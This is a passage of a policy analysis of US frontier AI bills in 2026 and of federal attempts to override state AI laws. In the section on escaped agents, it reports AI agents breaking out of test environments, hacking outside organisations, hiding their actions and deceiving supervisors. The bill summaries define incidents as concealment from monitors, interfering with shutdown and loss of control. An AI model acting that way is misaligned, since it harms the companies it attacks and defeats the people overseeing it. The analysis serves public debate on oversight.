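The definition clearly covers a model that gives a novice help not found in published sources with a pathogen that then makes 60 people seriously ill. It also clearly covers an agent that shuts down a power grid on its own and causes $3 billion in damage.

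If criminals used one model to carry out 100 separate attacks on hospitals and small firms, each costing $20 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. A prosecutor might argue that the campaign was one incident, but the bill has no rule for deciding this. The gap is serious because the evidence of harm is strongest for cyberattacks, and the damage could plausibly add up through many small attacks.

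The definition also leaves out most financial harm. The bill excludes losses in the value of equity, so if a model caused a crash that wiped $500 billion off share prices, none of that loss would count. The exclusion is sensible in one respect, because without it a fall in a developer's own share price could pass the threshold. The definition does not cover job losses or the erosion of civil liberties either, though S. 2938 would have had the Energy Department assess both.

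The bill handles publicly available information better than S. 5616, whose baseline included weaker AI models. H.R. 9925 excludes information only if people can find it in a similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, the bill's term for any general-purpose model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that DeepSeek's provides the same information. The weapons clause is less precise. It refers only to help that is "not publicly available", and help from a free open model arguably is available. Repeating the wording about foundation models in that clause would remove the ambiguity.

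The standard IVOs would apply is more troubling than these gaps. A developer achieves "acceptable levels" of mitigation if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 20,000 people, for an expected toll of 20 deaths a year. If the model also speeds up drug research enough to save 500 lives a year, it passes easily. On a simple comparison of expected lives, it would still pass if the chance of disaster were 1 in 50, which would raise the expected toll to 400 deaths a year.

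Regulators commonly weigh costs against benefits, and a zero-risk standard would ban every useful model. But this version lets a more useful model be more dangerous, regardless of whether the developer could have removed the danger cheaply. It would also require safety specialists to estimate the economic and medical benefits of a new technology, though they have no particular skill at this. The developer would know more about those benefits than anyone else and would have a strong incentive to be optimistic.

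### Auditors whom developers pay

The developer chooses and pays both kinds of assessor, so an assessor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them.

The rules for Birch's annual auditor are fairly light. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no license. Birch can hire a different auditor the next year after a harsh report, so an auditor can still lose money by being strict.

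The rules for IVOs are much stricter. An applicant must show the Under Secretary that it is independent from the AI industry, and its plan must explain how it will test developers and keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must also write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding sources. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and on threats to their independence.

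The best safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if a model it approved turns out not to meet the standard. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. A lenient IVO therefore risks its whole business. The rule answers much of the objection, if the Under Secretary is willing to enforce it.

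Franklin expects the bill to cover a "handful" of companies, and only some of them would be in the top tier. An IVO might therefore depend on one or two developers for nearly all its income, which would make it hard to stay independent of the industry. The bill does not limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client or require developers to change IVOs periodically, though the Under Secretary could add such rules.

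The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since no small testing firm could afford to be liable for a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill would protect even grossly negligent IVOs, so their main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their license.

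Although the sponsors apparently preferred a market, a simple improvement would be for the Under Secretary to assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a fee charged to the industry. Developers would still bear the cost but could no longer reward a lenient assessor.

Supporters generally reply to critics that a bill of this scope can pass. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but said the country needed something that could become law in the current Congress. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who isn't a sponsor, told an industry conference that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, as Saxena reported. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called the bill a "positive step"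 because it acknowledges that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight. This modest praise is about right, since even with the bill's gaps, officials would learn far more about frontier models than they can now demand to know.

### The bill in Congress

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for the parts within its jurisdiction, to the Science Committee. In September LegiScan listed three sponsors from each party, the same six who had supported the June draft, and no action since the day the bill was introduced. Obernolte told the conference that month that he hoped for a hearing in November. He thought the House could then combine the bill with the eleven others for a floor vote in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said. Even on that schedule, the Senate would have had about a month at most to pass the combined bill.

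On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill, but not its full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. The main change was to let states keep their own stricter laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Those duties fit well with the existing ones on internal use, because companies would do this work internally before releasing anything.

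Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Trahan will need him less from January, when Democrats take control of the House and Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to replace the Republican Brett Guthrie as chair of Energy and Commerce, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. She would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Obernolte, whom Trump has endorsed several times, could help with both.

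H.R. 9925 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Its sponsors would lose little procedural progress, since no committee had voted on it by September. Trahan could then introduce her revised version as a new bill. Obernolte could reintroduce the July text, but a Democratic chair would decide whether it got a hearing.

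## Other US bills of 2026 and the midterm elections

On 23 July 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, two other House members introduced a bill on shutting AI systems down. By December, Congress also had a bill to ban superintelligence, several frameworks for testing models and two proposals to let victims sue. Most of these followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers.

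### Escaped agents and an unmoved leadership

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the models also accessed four other services. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents were involved and that they tried to hide their actions. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organizations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just left Anthropic.

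Members of Congress responded quickly, though mostly with letters and new groups. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on S. 2938. Two representatives founded an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, and Solender reported that it would also start work on a federal framework.

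Neither chamber held a floor vote on a frontier safety bill before the election. Speaker Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He also argued that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. That argument has little force against incident reporting or a shutdown requirement, which would barely slow a careful company.

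In the Senate, the Republican whip, John Barrasso, told reporters he didn't see a solution ready for a vote. Roll Call also reported that Republican senators hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but still wanted the industry to write the first rules.

Trump became more enthusiastic about AI as the warnings grew. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to mean AI in general, though researchers use the word for a hypothetical system that would far surpass people.

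A week later, on 29 September, he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and the accord left open future regulation. AP describes its measures as largely voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking the law. The accord might still help supporters of legislation, because a chief executive who has agreed to outside audits can't easily tell Congress that they are unworkable.

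### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, to make sure that someone can turn a dangerous system off. The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- it operates a covered AI system or a product that contains one;
- it offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
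- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, which implies a threshold of about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That threshold would rise as computing got cheaper. If prices halved, it would be about 2.9 × 10^26. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could tighten them, which neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act would let an official do alone.

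The companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or all users, and shut the system down completely. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Homeland Security Department, would write the rules. It would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or switching customers to an earlier version. Gentler steps make sense because hospitals and power companies may come to depend on these systems, and a sudden shutdown could cause the kind of harm the bill is meant to prevent.

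CISA would have 90 days to issue the mandatory rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Congress should probably reverse the order.

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill's text counts any of these as an incident:

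- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only one of the four requires any damage. A model that briefly deceived its monitors and harmed nobody would qualify, though the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. But the Secretary can act only after an incident has happened. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill does not let the Secretary act on a prediction. If tests showed that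 a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which depends on an imminent risk, would cover that case better.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. The bill sets no end date for an order, so a company could remain shut down long after fixing the problem unless the Secretary or a court lifted it.

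The bill's most serious flaw is its exception for testing. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and so did the models from Anthropic and Meta, so a strict reading of the bill might not cover any of the incidents that made it prominent. Lieu certainly thinks it should cover them, and he cites the hacks as the reason for urgency in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A court could decide that a test ends once a model attacks a real company, since the bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence saying that the exception stops applying when a system affects anything outside the test.

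A kill switch also depends on somebody noticing the problem. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill would then give a company 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. Fifteen days is far too long for a shutdown power that begins with an incident.

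Even so, this is one of the more practical bills of 2026. Most of the large companies it covers can probably already do what it calls for with models on their own servers. Like the other bills, it would do little about open models.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on less powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for them.

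The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This is a tenth of the usual American threshold, and reaching it would cost about $7 million in computing at Heim and Koessler's prices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at roughly 9.7 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb used earlier, would fall about 3% short. The threshold would therefore catch a model trained with slightly more computing than DeepSeek's, which most American bills would miss, but it would also stop work at companies far from the frontier.

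The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition gives presidents unusually good incentives. A president who disliked regulation could block many safety laws by leaving posts empty, but under this bill empty posts would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted AI development to resume would have to set up the regulator first. The weakness is the phrase "fully staffed", because federal departments usually have vacancies and a later Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund enough positions. A fixed list of posts and rules would be a better condition.

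After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These rules would bring back the licensing that Hawley and Blumenthal had dropped and add the pre-training check MIRI wanted. The department would monitor models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forced to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

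Some of the bill's support came from inside the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

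Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If Chinese developers kept working, the pause might only change who built superintelligence. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement and use export controls in the meantime, but the American pause would not depend on reaching one. Whether pausing without one is wise depends largely on how close Chinese developers are and how likely an uncontrolled system is to be disastrous for everyone. Someone who agrees with Scholz that winning the race would also be fatal would accept losing the lead, but someone who thinks superintelligence can be controlled would not.

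### Would the ban cover today's models?

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

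The narrower version still doesn't specify which humans to compare with the system. Suppose officials test a model on 100 varied intellectual tasks, such as translating a contract, finding a software bug and planning an experiment. In this hypothetical test, the model does better than an average adult on 80 tasks. Compared with a specialist in each task, it does better on 20, equally well on 25 and worse on 55.

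| Comparison | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Probably covered | Covered |
| Specialist in each task | Arguably covered | Not covered |

The leading models of late 2026 could plausibly produce a pattern like this. An average adult can't translate Hungarian, write working software or prove a theorem, and these models can do all three to some degree. Under the average-adult reading, the bill would ban existing products and might require their destruction. The sponsors can't have intended this, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. A court might consider his remarks, but a developer facing 20 years in prison would want the answer in the statute. "Exceeds leading experts" would be much clearer, although the choice of tasks could still change the result.

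The clause about disempowering humanity is less likely to apply to current models. They can hack into companies, but no public evidence suggests that one could overthrow a government. Officials would have trouble proving that a future model could, because nobody can safely run a test that would settle the question.

A separate list of warning signs could matter more. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons. OpenAI's agents deceived their supervisors in July, so by his account the bill could ban the company's existing models. But Stan describes self-modification as something for the department to watch for, and Crowell & Moring treat similar abilities, such as breaking into secured systems, as part of the definition of superintelligence. The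 list would help a regulator decide what to investigate, but if it triggered an automatic ban, it would probably cover most frontier models already on sale.

### Standards and lawsuits

Other Democrats preferred to build on existing agencies. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework with six principles, which include enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to the National Law Review. The reporting duty would cover loss of control and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Her 2024 bill, by contrast, would have kept the AI Safety Institute's standards voluntary.

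Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the SAFE AI Act in July as part of a broader framework. The act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and it would prohibit software designed to bypass their safety controls. The ban is useful because most other bills regulate developers but not people who sell tools for removing safeguards. It would need an exception for researchers, who use the same tools to find weaknesses. In November, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another House bill.

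Two proposals rely on lawsuits instead. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. In the Hugging Face case, for example, a person who broke into the company's systems would have broken the law, but OpenAI could say that it never intended the intrusion. The CLAIM Act would focus on what the system did rather than what the developer intended, but many offenses require intent, and courts would have to decide how that requirement applies to a machine.

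Liability has a large advantage over the other proposals because it needs no new agency, budget or presidential appointment, so a hostile administration couldn't easily stop victims from using it.

### The election and what Democrats plan

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues suggest that voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI, which is probably true, but the mandate was not necessarily for frontier safety. The poll question combined AI with data centers, which affect electricity bills and local land, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Polls about AI itself are better evidence. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and in an October survey, 66% of registered voters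 wanted more regulation.

House Democrats' committee leaders had already asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This deadline is shorter than those in the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, but the request isn't binding. From January, Democrats will control the committees and can subpoena a company that refuses. A subpoena can get documents about a known incident but can't easily reveal one that nobody outside the company has heard of, so Congress would need a reporting law to learn about those.

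A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could help members understand such reports. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators with no power to subpoena witnesses or approve bills. Beyer, Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides lead the new caucus, which has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to ask contacts in industry, government and intelligence what happened and then advise Congress.

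Democrats also disagree about whether they need a dedicated committee. Lieu privately pitched a bipartisan select committee to his party's leaders before the election. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule one out. According to Lau and colleagues, by November some Democrats in line to chair committees were arguing against one because it could take over part of their work. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee but lost the Senate Democratic leadership election to Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of the proposal.

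A select committee would concentrate expertise, which matters when as many as eight House committees can claim jurisdiction over part of one bill. But select committees usually investigate and recommend, while the standing committees keep the power to write legislation. A select committee would help most if the House gave it that power, but the incoming chairs have the strongest reasons to object.

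Since December 2025, Democrats have used a smaller group of their own, which they created after Johnson refused to revive the bipartisan task force that Obernolte and Lieu had led, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. Its five members include Lieu and Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the committee handling the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that all five received outsized support from AI-linked donors and political groups. That could make them cautious about regulation, though Lieu wrote one of the stronger bills. Legislators may be influenced more by the threat of industry spending against them. The group Leading the Future spent over $8 million in a House primary against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law.

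### The chances of a law

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. She cites greater public interest and the pressure new state laws put on federal lawmakers. The failure to legislate after the July incidents is weaker evidence against her view than it seems, because even laws prompted by a crisis can take many months. Solender notes that crises tend to produce bipartisan laws, citing examples from the Congress that followed the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. But that Congress didn't pass its infrastructure bill until November 2021 or its semiconductor bill until July 2022. The House was also in recess for six weeks of autumn 2026.

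A moderate bill may be able to get sixty Senate votes. If Democrats stay united, they need four Republican votes, and Hawley already supports mandatory testing. Before their talks with Klobuchar stalled, Thune and Cruz had discussed letting the government block unsafe models.

Democratic unity may be harder to achieve, since Sanders wants a ban and Cantwell wants NIST standards. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, plans a national charter for AI companies, similar to the one for banks, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. For each Democratic senator who rejects a compromise as too weak, its supporters need one more Republican vote. Oversight could also take up much of the year. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations lawmakers have promised, and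 its latest entries are about Nvidia, government surveillance and Google's dealings with schools.

The veto is the biggest obstacle. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House framework of March 2026. But the aims AP lists from it, such as protecting children and containing electricity costs, don't include preventing a catastrophe. Democrats could follow his advice and still pass nothing on frontier risk unless they made frontier risk part of the bargain.

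The superintelligence ban therefore has almost no chance while Trump is president. A shutdown requirement or mandatory audits could pass if Congress attached them to the defense bill or another measure he wanted. He might accept audits more readily, since he has already signed an accord that includes them. Tillis suggested in September that Congress could write some of the industry's own commitments into law, but he will have left the Senate before it could vote on them.

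## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Congress has passed none of the frontier safety bills described so far. The reporting duties in Biden's order ended with the order, and the Commerce Department's testing center depends on voluntary agreements. The American laws that put general safety duties on frontier developers therefore come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. Faegre Drinker (2025) described it as the first law of its kind. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the amended text from the New York State Senate also has sections on transparency and reporting. Illinois legislators passed a third frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June 2026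 draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to override state AI laws. They first tried before any of these three laws was enacted.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

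The budget bill appealed to supporters of the ban because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules allow such a bill to include only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws affects neither. To get around this, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.5 billion fund for extending internet access. Under the later Senate text, a state that wanted part of $500 million in new BEAD money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

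The $500 million averages about $10 million per state, which a large state could easily turn down. Maria Cantwell and other opponents argued that the wording also put existing BEAD grants at risk. If they were right, few states could have afforded to refuse.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the clause's main Republican critics. Her state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she wanted Congress to pass protections for children before it overrode the states' protections. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's likeness, provided that they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That condition could have undone much of the exemption, since a company could argue in court that almost any child safety law was too burdensome.

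Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz voted for removal because supporters of the moratorium had nothing to gain from losing a recorded vote once the compromise had collapsed. The collapse is better evidence that support for the clause was weak, since Republicans held 53 seats and needed no Democratic votes but still could not agree on a version.

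### The defense bill and the executive order

Republicans tried again within five months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. House leaders hoped to put it in the annual defense bill but gave up in early December, and the bill became law without it.

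Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks. The Senate had removed a similar condition from the budget bill in July.

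The administration still needed Congress to pass any lasting measure, and on 20 March 2026 it published its framework of recommendations for legislation to set a national standard. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

### What an order can do to a state law

An executive order can't repeal or suspend a state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and so can a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress gave it. An executive order is neither, so SB 53 remained just as binding after Trump signed Order 14365.

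The president can still put pressure on a state in three ways. He can have the Justice Department sue, but it must persuade a judge with an argument that doesn't rest on the order, such as that the state law unduly burdens interstate commerce. He can have agencies attach conditions to grants, if the statute behind the grant allows it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the BEAD condition. He can also ask agencies to claim that existing federal law already displaces state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this on 1 July 2026, when it proposed a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, and asked for comments. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

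Legal pressure can lead a state to change its law even when the legal case against it is doubtful. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The suits may have sped up the change, though Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the act since 2024. The act dealt mainly with discrimination in automated decisions such as hiring, so replacing it changed little for frontier safety.

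In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. The letter had no legal force, but it probably did more against state frontier rules than the order had. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

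Trump could still use the order under a Democratic Congress. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the midterm elections do not rescind the order or disband the litigation task force.

### Four clauses and one California duty

The wording of the preemption clauses in Congress changed a great deal between May 2025 and November 2026. A good way to compare them is by how each would affect the duty to report incidents under California's SB 53. That law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

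Under the House's 2025 version of the ten-year ban, California could have passed SB 53 but could not have enforced its reporting duty until 2035. No federal official would have received the reports instead. Under Senator Cruz's version, California could have kept enforcing the duty by giving up the federal funding tied to the ban.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Hendrix reported that it preserved laws of general application and state authority over anything that happens at or after a model's deployment. The freeze would have expired along with the main federal duties.

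Lawyers and journalists disagreed about whether the bill would preempt the state frontier laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not preempt them. Saxena reported that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" them and named two other California laws it would cover, one on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

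Incident reporting shows why the question was hard. If a model deceives its developer during training, the incident belongs to development, but the draft left the same behavior after release to the states. California might have had to split one reporting duty into two, and a developer could have argued about which half applied. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

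Section 9 of the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, dropped the draft's distinction between development and deployment. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. According to Lori Trahan's office, the narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the draft.

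The narrower clause is more dangerous to SB 53 than the broader one because it clearly covers incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. However, a court might take the word "new" to mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case the federal law would preempt Fiefia's next bill but not SB 53. The sponsors can't want that, and they should say so in the text.

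The timing is a bigger problem. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would take effect immediately, while the federal system of private assurance would take years to set up. Incident reporting would have a similar but shorter gap, because the bill gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to create the channel through which developers must report. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary took all 180 days, the channel would not exist until 28 August. If a model deceived its developer that June in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, California could no longer demand a report and the federal government might have no way to receive one. Developers would still have to call law enforcement if lives were in imminent danger. According to Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research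 Institute has asked Congress to let state laws stand until their federal replacements are ready, which would fix the timing problem and require only one sentence in the bill.

Trahan's November summary changes section 9 to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. The federal bill would probably override California's current reporting rule, which is less protective in two ways. SB 53 allows 15 days to report, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, and it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the federal bill counts any loss of control. California could then pass a stricter rule, which the July bill would not have allowed. The table adds a hypothetical California rule that would require every report within 24 hours.

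| Clause | SB 53's 15-day rule | An imaginary 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, House version (May 2025) | Unenforceable until 2035 | Unenforceable until 2035 |
| Three-year freeze (June 2026 draft) | Disputed | Disputed |
| Section 9 (July 2026) | Displaced, if "new" covers existing laws | Barred |
| Floor (November 2026 revision) | Probably displaced as weaker | Survives |

Somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means, because laws differ in more than their deadlines. New York's law will also give developers 72 hours, so it would be equally protective on that point. Another state's law might have a slower deadline but cover more kinds of incident. Comparing that law with the federal one provision by provision would give a different answer from comparing the two as a whole. The full text of the revised bill may yet settle this.

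### The argument for one rule

Erin Houchin, who backed both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, warned in June against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", MeriTalk reported. Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. He gave more specific examples at a December panel, covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said some states' online safety laws require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He also said states could define AI products differently, and small businesses might leave a state rather than work out whether they comply.

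These costs are real, but most of them don't come from the frontier laws. SB 53 and its counterparts apply to a handful of very large companies, and the June draft borrowed from these laws, so it can't differ much from them. A developer that has an incident might have to send similar reports to two or three state offices, which any company able to pay for training a frontier model can afford. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own.

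CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, the estimate is about state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it gives very little reason to displace three laws on catastrophic risk.

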